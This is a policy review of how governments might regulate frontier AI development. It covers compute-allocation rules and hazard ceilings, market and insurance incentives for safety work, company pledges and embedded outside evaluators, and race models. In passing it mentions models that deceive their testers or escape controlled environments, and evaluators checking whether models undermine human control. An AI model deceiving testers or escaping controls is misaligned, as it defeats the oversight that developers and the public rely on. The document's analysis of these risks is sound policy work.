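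This "learn-then-replay" policy stays within the ceiling if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent under the policy, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the policy's benefit because the 75 percent figure uses Gan's original productivity assumption, and full speed would be more dangerous if research were less productive. For productivity between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed value, Gan neither provides a policy that stays within the ceiling nor shows that none exists.

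Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Almost all of that loss would come in the first two and a half years, when they would receive nothing. The five-year figure looks small only because AI services are worth much more in the later years of the model.

Most of the protection comes from the extra safety research, and relatively little from the ceiling itself. A developer that stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would comply with the rule and still have a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in that time. A government that cares about total risk should therefore set a limit on the total, which Gan calls a cumulative-hazard budget, or at least not treat a monthly cap as proof of safety.

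The result also depends on early knowledge remaining useful. If half of it is lost as models become stronger, the policy works only if safety research is more productive than Gan assumes. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time for a year's pause moves from the start of the takeoff period to its ninth month. But a pause can come too late, because three quarters of the danger from developing at full speed falls in the last three months, when merely operating the newest model is risky.

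If safety research produces nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe, because the developer takes the same steps but spends longer operating each dangerous model. In Gan's scenario, minimum compute shares would then raise that chance by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring researchers to use older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

These figures are estimates, not measurements. The 75 percent comes from one group's worked example, and Gan notes that other forecasts are much lower. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome range from 5 to 10 percent. The productivity figure is based on the AI Futures Project's judgment that strict safety rules would reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a year's pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the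 risk to fall that far.

### Choosing a rule without knowing how well safety research works

A government could regulate only how developers use their compute, instead of setting a ceiling on hazard. The delay is then known in advance, but the remaining risk depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A ceiling limits the risk, but the delay then depends on that productivity. If productivity is half of what Gan assumes, a developer that slows down to respect the ceiling finishes up to 25 months late instead of 12, and at a quarter it is 52 months late.

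Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers how to choose such a rule before anyone knows how safety research works. He compares rules by their regret, the extra risk from not having known the truth. Suppose one rule leaves a 30 percent risk if safety research works well and 60 percent if it works badly, while another leaves 35 percent and 50 percent in the same two cases. The first rule's largest regret is 10 points, which occurs if research works badly, and the second's is 5 points, which occurs if it works well. A government that wants to minimize its largest possible regret would choose the second rule.

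Gan applies this test to 13 possible safety technologies. They differ in how productive safety research is, how well its results carry over to stronger models, whether it also makes models more capable, and whether the danger continues after takeoff. The rule must set each use's share of compute in advance. In the main comparison, customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

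Uncertainty about how productive safety research is matters very little. In the ten technologies where safety work doesn't improve capability, the chosen rule is within 0.15 percentage points of the best rule on the same list. When safety work does improve capability, the gap rises to 5.9 points if customers can use all the compute that capability research frees at the end. Knowing in advance whether safety work improves capability would eliminate this gap, but knowing whether safety research is weak would not reduce it.

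This is consistent with the result about ceilings. A government that promises a certain level of hazard has to know how much research is needed to reach it. A government that only divides up compute can choose nearly the same division whether research is strong or weak, because customers give up the same amount either way and the other divisions would do no better.

Even the best available rule can leave a high risk of catastrophe. If Gan's original assumptions about safety research are correct, the best fixed rule raises safety research's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent, taking the extra compute from customers, and lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51 percent without taking more from customers. But if the danger continues after the takeoff period, the rule chosen for its low regret leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan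 tested only a limited list of fixed rules, so a more flexible one might do better.

### What officials have to observe

Officials can't enforce a limit if they can't tell whether a company is complying. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe for each proposal. The last column of the table adds infrastructure that could provide this information.

| Limit | What officials must observe | Infrastructure |
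|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | How the company classifies its compute, and what safety research it publishes | Compute reporting, with audits to check the categories |
| Pause in which all compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves a model | Compute reporting and inspections |
| Pause in which compute moves to safety research | That capability research has stopped and the safety research is genuine | Audit access |
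| Lag on the models used for AI research | Which model the company's researchers use | Audit access to internal records |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | The hazard itself, as independent assessors judge it | Audit access and an agreed standard for estimating risk |

The reporting duty that BIS proposed in 2024 would have covered little of this, since it did not require companies to disclose how they divide their compute. Officials can detect large amounts of compute and distinguish training from serving customers. Distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder, especially since the same experiment can serve both. Auditors would need technical skill to tell them apart and a standard for classifying research.

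Companies don't yet keep the necessary accounts of their compute use. According to Anthropic's registration statement, which Gan cites, the company plans its compute as a single pool instead of by task. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute, but it based this estimate on approximate labels for one week. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 commits them to internal controls and independent auditors, but it sets no amount of compute for safety research.

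A strict limit can also be ineffective if the agency applying it lacks capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed federal framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation wasn't finished by a deadline. CAISI would therefore need enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Definitions also take time. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition.

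The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to pace development, even with little time to prepare. That is plausible for a crude measure such as an order to stop large training runs, because only a few companies do them and a violation would be hard to hide from their staff. It is much less plausible for a hazard ceiling, which depends on assessors and methods that don't yet exist.

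The government would need those assessors early, because Gan's learn-then-replay policy starts on the first day of the takeoff period, when AI can first do all software engineering, and nobody knows when that will be. Better measurement could also spare customers a large loss of services. If a government can show that safety research is at least as productive as Gan assumes, instead of 69 percent as productive, the policy of this kind that sacrifices the fewest services would give up 4.1 percent of them over five years instead of 13 percent.

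Companies have an interest in who controls such decisions, but some accept the need for public information. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that governments need institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and monitor its progress, and that no single company should decide how fast AI develops. This argument supports reporting and audits more clearly than it supports any particular limit.

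### Rivals, unmeasured hazard and lost benefits

A country that slows its own developers may lose its lead to a foreign rival, whose models could be just as dangerous. Gan models the rival only as the 12-month deadline, so it cannot respond, for example by speeding up when it sees a chance to overtake. The AI Futures Project estimates the current lead at four to eight months, though it expects a rival to need about a year to catch up because progress becomes harder without a leader to follow. If the lead allowed only six months of delay, the developer would have 24 months instead of 30 for the same 17.2 months of safety work, and the minimum productivity would rise from 57 to 72 percent of the assumed value. A short lead therefore makes strict limits harder to keep and an agreement with the rival more valuable.

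Hazard is also extremely hard to estimate for a catastrophe that has never happened. A company with a monthly hazard of 1.6 percent, the ceiling in Gan's scenario, would have an 82 percent chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe, and a company three times as dangerous would still have a 56 percent chance. After a year without disaster, assessors would therefore have little evidence about which company they were looking at. They would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether models deceive their testers or escape from controlled environments, and on expert opinion about what it means, so two honest assessors could reach very different figures. A limit on compute use doesn't require a hazard estimate, but without one nobody can promise how much risk remains.

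Finally, limits deprive people of useful AI. Gan reports lost services and catastrophe risk separately, without weighing one against the other. A rough calculation can combine them by assuming that a catastrophe would end all AI services and that nothing matters except five years of those services. At full speed, people have a 25 percent chance of receiving all of them. With the learn-then-replay policy, they have a 92 percent chance of receiving 87 percent of them, or 80 percent on average. On these figures, the policy is better even for customers who care only about the services.

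If the danger is much lower, the policy delivers fewer services on average than full speed does. Suppose the full-speed risk is 10 percent and the policy reduces the hazard in the same proportion, to a risk of about 0.6 percent. People then receive 90 percent of the services on average at full speed and 86 percent under the policy. The two options break even at a full-speed risk of about 14 percent. Below that, the policy has to be justified by the lives it saves and by everything after the first five years, which may well be enough.

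But if the danger is lower, a milder policy would also be enough. At a full-speed risk of 10 percent, Gan's equations imply that a developer could stay within the original ceiling by spending less than three months on safety research alone, then returning to its usual development path and safety share. The appropriate severity of an early limit therefore depends heavily on the risk estimate, which ranges from 5 to 75 percent among the sources Gan cites.

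## Whether public measures draw in private safety work or replace it

Companies that sell AI already spend money on making it safer, because customers avoid products that embarrass them. The value of a public measure therefore depends on how it changes the total amount of safety work, including any private work it draws in or replaces.

### What the market supplies without government

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that rents its language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs, but if it gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The provider doesn't bear these losses directly, but it can still gain from safety work because the agencies will pay more for access to a safer model.

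Both sides can pay for further training that prevents such accidents. An agency's cost per unit of output is

a + b / N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for imperfect training, N is the amount of safety training from both sides, and β is how quickly errors fall as N grows. An agency adds training until another unit costs more than it saves. If the provider has not already gone further, the total reaches a target of

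N* = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

where λ is the agency's price for a unit of training and A is how strongly its profit depends on its costs.

Competition pushes this target above the level that maximises the industry's joint profit, because an agency with lower costs takes sales from its rivals. For four agencies with moderately similar products (0.5 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each agency aims for 41 percent more safety training than would maximise joint profit. That is still 6 percent less than would be best if consumers' gains from the market were also counted. Adding more competitors, however, lowers the target because it shrinks each agency's profit.

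The provider may do too little safety training because it pays the full cost, while the agencies keep part of the gain when they bargain over fees. The agencies would together be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates separately. Competition among a frontier developer's customers is therefore a much stronger reason to expect safety work from the customers than from the developer.

The model covers errors that become steadily rarer with more training, such as toxic language or unqualified advice. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and counts harm to outsiders only if it leads to a fine or a lost sale for a firm.

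Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds the same gap in the frontier AI industry. Models that invent facts are hard to sell to banks, so developers have a commercial reason to fix them. Preventing a rare disaster doesn't reliably give a developer an advantage over its rivals. Trout cites a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, fewer experts said it should be prioritized "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the neglected part of safety research.

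### How public work can replace private work

Under Tsoy's target, extra safety training from the provider can replace the agency's contribution without making the chatbot safer. Suppose the agency aims for 100 units and the provider supplies 30, so the agency adds 70. If the provider raises its contribution to 50, the agency cuts its own to 50 and the total stays the same. The total rises only if the provider supplies more than 100 by itself. Tsoy doesn't consider free safety data from a government, but the formula implies that it would also displace the agency's data, so public spending might not make the chatbot safer.

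Rules can also replace private safety work. If a government audits the provider's model and requires a minimum amount of safety training, the provider may just take over work that its customers were doing. But a minimum safety level for the finished product raises safety whenever it is stricter than the customers' own target.

A government can also fine companies for accidents, which raises b, or subsidise safety training, which lowers λ. In the formula, doubling b and halving λ have the same effect on safety, and with β equal to 1, either raises the target by 41 percent. But they differ in who pays. If the companies do nearly all the safety work themselves, doubling the penalty raises their safety spending by 41 percent, while a half-price subsidy lowers it by 29 percent and the government spends as much as they do. The subsidy therefore increases safety but replaces some private spending.

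Tsoy sees a drawback in each instrument. Audits and fines need no additional public funds, but they reduce profits, and a very strict rule could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but need public money, and who should receive them depends on whether customers still invest in safety. As long as customers do, only a subsidy to them raises the total. Once they have stopped, the subsidy should go to the provider. All these results assume perfect enforcement, which is a strong assumption for harms that officials can't yet measure.

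### Insurance as a source of private audits

An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to inspect the company it insures, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse cover to the riskiest applicants. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. Trout asks when the first effect outweighs the second. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance but did not fund the research.

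Insurers already offer AI policies for small and medium product failures, where customers' complaints give developers much of the same incentive to prevent harm. Trout expects a larger benefit from insurance against catastrophes that harm third parties, but he doubts that the market will provide it on its own. He proposes a law requiring frontier developers to insure against such risks, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders. The mutual could audit every member and pay for research that helps them all, so no developer could save money by leaving the research to its rivals.

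His main precedent is nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators began substantial private safety work. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants, and a mutual insurer that covers only members of the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums. The operators had already held liability insurance before the accident, and since 1975 the law had made them share one another's losses above a certain amount, but neither arrangement had led them to inspect each other. They began only after the accident, under a federal regulator that could revoke their licences, and some scholars argue that the threat of stricter regulation has kept the system working. The nuclear case is therefore at least as much evidence that regulators crowd in private safety work as that insurers do. It also covers only one industry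 and has no comparison case.

Insurers would pay only for research that reduces claims on the products they insure. That might include better tests for dangerous abilities, but not a new way of building AI that was safe by design, since it would not reduce claims on existing policies. Such exploratory research is expensive at the start, and competitors can use the results for free. Trout concludes that public grants "remain essential" for it. These grants are also unlikely to crowd out much private work, because companies and insurers would have done little of this research without them.

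Trout also warns of charity hazard, the problem already seen with floodplain investors who expect a government rescue. A public emergency team could have the same effect on AI developers unless the developers have to pay the bill afterwards. Trout found little sign of such charity after the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services.

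### Voluntary pledges and their reversal

Companies can also promise safety work to the public. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied the release of more dangerous models to stronger safeguards. It promised to define its fourth level of risk by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025, it released a model under third-level protections without the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

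Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause after less than two and a half years, at a time when keeping it could have meant falling behind competitors. Companies are most likely to drop a voluntary commitment when keeping it would hurt them most, which is also when the public most needs it.

Commitments to outside evaluation have grown over the same period. In July 2024, Anthropic said that demand for tests of dangerous abilities exceeded supply and offered to pay other organisations to develop them, according to the French report *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks*. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit evaluator, describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic pledged to let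 outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. Its signatories committed to internal safety controls, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), who wrote in Fortune about a "giant loophole" in the deal, runs a firm that provides AI assurance, and companies that sell audits have an interest in stricter terms.

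### What the companies had done by December 2026

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the terms and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A month later, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them described their own conditions, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises the work of all four, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) examines the restrictions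 on them.

| Company and evaluator | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six staff assess risk, with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
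| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months checking whether models undermine human control | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which employees they may interview |
| OpenAI: METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
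| OpenAI: Goodfire | Studies models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

These arrangements provide much more independent scrutiny than a company assessing itself. METR can publish findings that Anthropic dislikes and can publicly dispute a redaction. Apollo Research may tell the public what limited its work. But OpenAI's programme fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

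The accord's own timetable came later still, on 3 December, when the White House announced that the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They would also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore had outside evaluators at work before the deadline, but the accord still consisted mostly of promises.

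It is hard to credit the accord with bringing in the evaluators. METR's pilot came seven months before the accord, and both companies had made their pledges more than two weeks before signing. The companies were also under pressure from the break-in and, in OpenAI's case, from a lawsuit that the state of California filed the week OpenAI announced its assessors. But OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the accord, so the accord may have helped turn a pledge into a contract.

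The accord may also have lowered the standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but plainly falls short of Altman's pledge, and he points out that OpenAI mentioned only the accord. If a weak public commitment gives a company a respectable reason to abandon a stronger private one, the public measure has crowded out safety work without any public spending. One announcement isn't enough to show that this happened, and Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

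### Looking for effects of public measures

A government that wants to create a market for AI audits could require them by law or set an example with its own testing. The most useful evidence on legal requirements comes from New York City, where employers that use automated hiring tools must obtain an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law gives employers considerable freedom to decide whether it covers their tools, so many of the others may not have broken it. An audit law evidently creates little work for auditors if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them. That would be harder for frontier developers because they are few and well known.

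In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the British government counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the country, 84 of them specialists, and estimated that the sector added about £1 billion to the economy. Britain had no general law requiring AI audits, so demand evidently came from elsewhere. But the count was taken at a single point in time and covers all kinds of assurance, most of which have little to do with catastrophic risk, so it isn't enough to determine how many firms exist because of the government's testing institute. METR began as part of another non-profit in 2022 and Apollo Research started in 2023, both before the institute opened in November 2023.

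Public research calls provide better evidence of private money joining public money. In July 2025, the British institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the first backers, and OpenAI later added £5.6 million. These contributions are crowding in if the companies wouldn't otherwise have spent the money on safety. But OpenAI had launched a $10 million grant programme for similar research in 2023 without any public fund to join, so at least part of its contribution might have gone to outside researchers anyway.

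None of this identifies cause and effect. The best study that does is on defence research. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) tested whether government-funded research and development (R&D) raises companies' own R&D spending. Governments may fund industries that are already about to grow, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They instead divided each country's total defence research budget among industries according to their usual shares. Wars and politics drive that total, so it changes for reasons that have little to do with any one industry's commercial prospects. Using data on OECD industries and French firms, they found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded R&D led to roughly 5 percent more privately funded R&D. Companies employed more researchers, so the extra money didn't simply raise the pay of existing ones.

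A government can't use that percentage to forecast private spending on AI safety, because the effect of each extra unit of public money depends on how much each side already spends. If the government spends 10 units and companies spend 100, one extra public unit would draw in five private units. If the government spends 100 and companies spend 10, ten extra public units would draw in only half a private unit. Defence research also gives companies skills and equipment they can use in products, whereas much of the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe goes to other people. The study measures all private research, so the same result in AI could mean that public grants led developers to spend more on making models more capable. With so few experts available, new public money might also at first only move them between employers.

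Charities may be a closer analogy for non-profit evaluators. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that government grants crowded out private donations by about 75 percent, almost entirely because the charities did less fundraising. A government that supports an independent evaluator could reduce this effect by making its grant depend on matching donations.

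### Reporting, audits, standards and grants

Requiring companies to report their compute use replaces little private work, since only the company has the figures. If the report must include safety test results, as the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024, a company that has no results may have to run the tests. This is only a weak reason to think reporting rules draw in private safety work, because nobody has measured the effect and the extra spending could go to lawyers rather than testing.

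The evidence suggests that audit access increases outside evaluation, with moderate confidence for companies that already let outside evaluators in. An audit also requires the company to contribute secure access and engineers' time. It is much less certain that total safety work rises. A developer might still do less of its own testing, and a public institute that hired METR's staff would weaken an evaluator that both Anthropic and OpenAI depend on. Public auditors are least likely to replace private testing if they look for what the company's tests missed and leave the company responsible for routine tests.

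Standards make testing cheaper, which in Tsoy's model leads to more testing, even if companies spend less of their own money on it. OpenAI has remarked that embedded evaluation has no standards, which suggests a gap that a public body could fill. But companies might treat the minimum as the target, as OpenAI may have done with the accord. The evidence weakly favours the view that standards draw in private safety work. It would be stronger for a standard that required companies to explain publicly why they had abandoned a more demanding promise.

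Grants for exploratory research have the strongest case. Companies and insurers have little reason to pay for this research, and the defence study found that direct public support for research drew in private research. The study supports moderate confidence that such grants would add to private safety research, but much less confidence about the size of the effect, because it covers another industry and counts research of every kind.

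## Whether public measures speed up, slow down or move AI development

A public measure can change not only how much safety work companies do but also how much AI they deploy, how soon and where. Whether they deploy more or less, and sooner or later, depends partly on profit.

Suppose a product would bring in $10 million and its developer expects accidents to cost $9 million, leaving a profit of $1 million. Meeting a new technical standard costs $2 million. If the standard reduces the expected cost of accidents to $6 million, the profit doubles to $2 million and the developer has a reason to sell more. If the standard reduces the expected cost of accidents only to $8 million, the profit disappears and the developer may cancel the launch. A clear standard can also encourage investment even if it prevents no accidents, because investors know what a company must do before it may sell.

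Whether a company can avoid a legal duty by moving depends on what triggers the duty. If a country requires reports only on training runs within its borders, a developer can avoid them by renting computers abroad, so the rule encourages relocation. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the training took place, so a developer can avoid it only by giving up European customers. This kind of rule encourages withdrawal from the market, which, unlike relocation, would not show up in a count of data centres.

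### Better controls and wider deployment

The closest AI counterpart to building behind a levee is a model of firms that use AI and may suffer a security breach. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, has a firm choose how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the firm has organised its work to use it, and λ scales the damage from a breach. The first two terms are the gain from using AI, which grows more slowly as deployment spreads. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, and λαθ is the damage it does. Damage rises with capability because the model covers firms that give more capable systems wider access to data and more authority to act.

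If λθ is at least 1, the firm's best choice is to deploy θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ) units. Without any risk, it would deploy θ + μ. If θ = 4 and μ = 10, for example, a firm facing no risk would deploy 14 units, while a firm with λ = 9 would deploy only 3. Better controls, such as limits on which files an AI system can open, might reduce λ to 4, and the firm would then deploy 7.

The firm's profit rises from 4.5 to 24.5, but its expected loss from breaches also rises, from 18 to 28. Each unit is safer, but there are more than twice as many, and the firm accepts a higher chance of a breach because a breach now does less damage per unit. In this example, λ would have to fall below 0.56 before expected losses returned to their original level. If customers suffered further losses in proportion to the firm's own, they would be worse off with the moderate improvement than with none. The figures are invented,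 and the result would be better if the firm expanded less, but the example shows that effective security controls can cause the levee problem.

Controls also affect how firms respond to better AI. With weaker controls (λ = 9), raising capability from 4 to 5 reduces deployment from 3 to 2.6, because the extra danger outweighs the extra productivity. With stronger controls (λ = 4), the same increase in capability raises deployment slightly. A standard that improved access controls could therefore speed up the adoption of each new generation of models.

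Choi's result concerns a firm's own controls, so it applies to a public standard only if the standard changes what firms do. There seems to be room for such a change, since 74 percent of organisations in a 2026 survey that Choi cites gave AI agents more privileges than the agents needed. But the survey doesn't show that more capable systems receive more authority, and the surprising results in Choi's model depend on that assumption. If firms can give a better AI system no more access than the old one had, better AI increases deployment in the usual way.

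### Which company has to meet the standard

Many AI products pass through two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for, say, hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a minimum safety standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the specialist.

The order of moves explains why. The regulator announces the standard, and the two companies agree on how to share revenue. The developer then builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist raises that level before the product goes on sale. If either company walks away, neither earns anything.

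In a simple example, the product earns 4 for each unit of safety, the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, and each pays the square of the number of units it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit and earns 3, and the product has a safety level of 2. Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.6. The specialist must meet that standard even if the developer does no safety work, so the developer does none and earns 3.2. The specialist does all the work and earns 0.64, and safety falls from 2 to 1.6. A standard below 1.5 would have no effect, because the developer would earn more by continuing to contribute.

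This example keeps the revenue shares fixed. In the full model, the companies bargain over them after hearing the rule, and Laufer and colleagues find that the rule still backfires in a wide range of cases. The main conditions are that the developer would have done some safety work without the rule and that the specialist would have made a profit.

Standards on both companies can do much better. Suppose the developer has to reach a safety level of 1.5 and the finished product 3. Each company then adds 1.5 units of safety and earns 3.75, so the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Without the standards, both did too little safety work to maximize their own profits because, like the provider in Tsoy's model, each paid for its work but had to share the gains, and the two standards commit them to doing more. If the rule applied to the developer alone,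 safety would rise only to 2.5 and the developer's profit would fall to 2.75.

In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies also choose how well the product performs. They find cases where standards on both companies improve both safety and performance. In one example, a developer supplies three specialists. A standard on the specialists alone makes two of the three products less safe, but adding a standard for the developer prevents this without reducing performance.

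A standard can also be too strict for any product to survive. In the simple example, the companies would abandon the product if it had to reach a level above 8, because they could not both cover their costs. The model assumes that customers pay more for safety and that nobody cheats. It is therefore more informative about reliability, which hospitals can see and value, than about rare disasters that harm other people.

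### Launching first or letting a rival experiment

Rivalry affects when a company launches as well as what it launches. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), describes two companies that can each launch immediately or spend one period testing. (Jay Pil Choi is not the author of the security model.) A launch reveals whether the technology is safe, and a company withdraws unsafe technology. If one company launches before the other, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival launches.

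Suppose each company's technology has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A company with the market to itself earns 1 per period if its technology is safe and loses 1 if it isn't, so launching immediately loses 0.10 on average in the first period. A perfect test would avoid this loss, and the companies' combined earnings would be highest if both tested first. But if only one company launched early, it would keep 80 percent of the market. If the two technologies are unrelated, that advantage is worth about 0.06 on average. This is less than the 0.10 loss, so a company wouldn't launch alone. It would launch if it expected its rival to, however, because the two would then share the market and the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues call this case a race driven by fear of missing out.

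If both technologies have the same flaws, the early launcher's advantage is worth 0.135, and each company launches immediately whatever the other does. This is because when one technology is safe, the other is too, so a safe early launcher always faces a competitor later and gains more from a head start. Better tests alone won't stop such a race, since the test in this example is already perfect. A public standard might even encourage the race if it led developers to build more similar systems.

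Companies can also earn less by launching too late. Suppose that both technologies have the same flaws and a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, the test catches three quarters of faults, and an early launcher keeps 60 percent of the market. Together, the companies would earn 0.20 if both launched immediately and about 0.14 if both waited. But a company that launched alone would earn 0.04, less than the 0.07 it would earn if both waited. Both therefore wait, because each would prefer the other to run the experiment by launching first.

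This free-riding reduces profits but may be good for everyone else. If the harm from an unsafe launch is very large and both periods count about equally, society does best when nobody launches in the first period. In the model, an unsafe system can be withdrawn. If it could not be, the case for delay would presumably be stronger.

Choi and colleagues recommend making developers liable for harm, but not necessarily all of it. A developer receives only part of its product's benefit, so full liability could make it too cautious. If customers gain as much from a safe product as the developer does, the developer should pay for half of the harm. This gives a single developer the right incentive but doesn't remove the rivalry between developers. A government would also have to reduce the advantage of being first or encourage more varied technology. It may have few ways to do either, so Choi and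 colleagues think direct regulation of risky launches may be justified.

### The number of racers and the price of compute

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Beyond a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them.

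Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on whether there are more or fewer companies than that same number. With only a few companies, extra resources may leave more for safety. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda's suggestion that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

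A compliance cost that drove small frontier developers out could therefore make the race slower and safer, although the same cost might reduce useful competition elsewhere in the industry. A reporting duty that takes each company a few hundred hours a year is unlikely to drive anyone out. Outside audits could slow the race in another way, by making a company's promise to develop AI more slowly and safely easier to believe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can convincingly commit to such an approach, its rivals should slow down too.

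Governments might also make computing power more expensive, for example with a tax. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) work out when this increases safety if all the companies are alike. Let α be the percentage by which safety improves when a company spends 1 percent more compute on it, β the same figure for performance, and θ the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 percent. A higher price increases safety only if

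θ > α/β

If safety and performance respond equally to compute, a compute tax reduces the danger only if θ is above 1. More powerful models must then be so much harder to make safe that doubling the compute for both purposes would leave the company with a less safe model. If θ is below 1, the tax does more harm by reducing safety work than good by limiting performance. No measured value of θ is available for frontier models, so a government can't assume that a compute tax would reduce the danger.

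### When waiting offers no protection

In investment theory, a company facing a large and irreversible loss should be slow to act. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this reasoning fails if everyone suffers the loss, whoever causes it.

Suppose two rivals could each deploy AGI at a cost of 10. There is an 80 percent chance that the AGI is safe, and then whoever deploys first gains 100 and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, each loses 500. Deploying first has an expected value of −30, while letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −100. Each therefore prefers to deploy, though both would be better off if nobody did. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the expected values would be −130 and −200. The gap would still be 70, so a bigger catastrophe gives neither rival a stronger reason to hold back.

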